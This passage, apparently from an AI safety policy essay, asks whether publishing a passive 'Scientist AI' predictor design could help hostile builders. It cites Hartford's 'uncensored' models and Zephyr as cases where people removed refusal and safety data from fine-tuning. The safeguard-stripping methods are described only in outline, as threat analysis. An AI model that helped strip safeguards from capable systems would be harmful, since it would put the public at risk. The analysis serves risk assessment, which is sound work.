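The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, combines the two qualities. For a yes-or-no question, it is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so the first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second scores zero, the best possible score. Ren and colleagues found that the models' Brier scores correlated about 96% with their accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone correlated only 20%. If LawZero published only a good Brier score, readers could not tell whether the Predictor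 was unusually well calibrated or just accurate. They would learn that it forecasts well, which is what someone building an agent would want to know.

### How far these cases apply to a passive design

Most of the companies that used these methods wanted better products. OpenAI, Meta and Google were already among the strongest AI developers, and they kept at least some of the safeguards. The worry about a passive design is that a reckless or hostile builder would remove its safeguards.

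People have left out safety parts before, though on a much smaller scale. In May 2023, the software engineer Eric Hartford released "uncensored" versions of an open language model. Hartford took the data that others had used to train the model to follow instructions, removed the answers that contained refusals or moralising, and repeated the training.

In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face released Zephyr, which was built on an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. The team trained it on GPT-4's ratings of answers from various models, using a simpler alternative to RLHF that took only a few hours. According to Zephyr's documentation, removing the safety-related parts of the data made the model more helpful and raised its score on MT-Bench, but also made it more likely to produce "problematic text" on request.

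Zephyr is good evidence for premise 3, that people can leave out the safety parts and still have a system that works. It also shows that they may do so without bad intentions, because the Hugging Face team was openly trying to build a better chatbot. Neither Zephyr nor Hartford's models could do much damage, but the same approach might produce something far more dangerous if a builder used it on a much more capable model.

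Both examples also depended on other people releasing weights. RLHF, Constitutional AI and similar methods change a model that already exists, so they were of little use to small builders until companies such as Meta and Mistral released models they could use. A passive design would instead describe how to build the model itself. Building a model is much more expensive than changing one, so the design would be harder for a small group to use. It could also be more valuable, since nearly all of the computation behind InstructGPT went into training GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from.

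The earlier publications may therefore make a passive design more dangerous than it would have been in 2016. At that time, someone with an excellent predictor would have had to work out how to train it towards a goal. Today, papers on RLHF and its successors explain how to do this for language models, and free software carries out most of the steps. A hostile builder might need to adapt these methods to a Scientist AI, but would no longer have to invent them.
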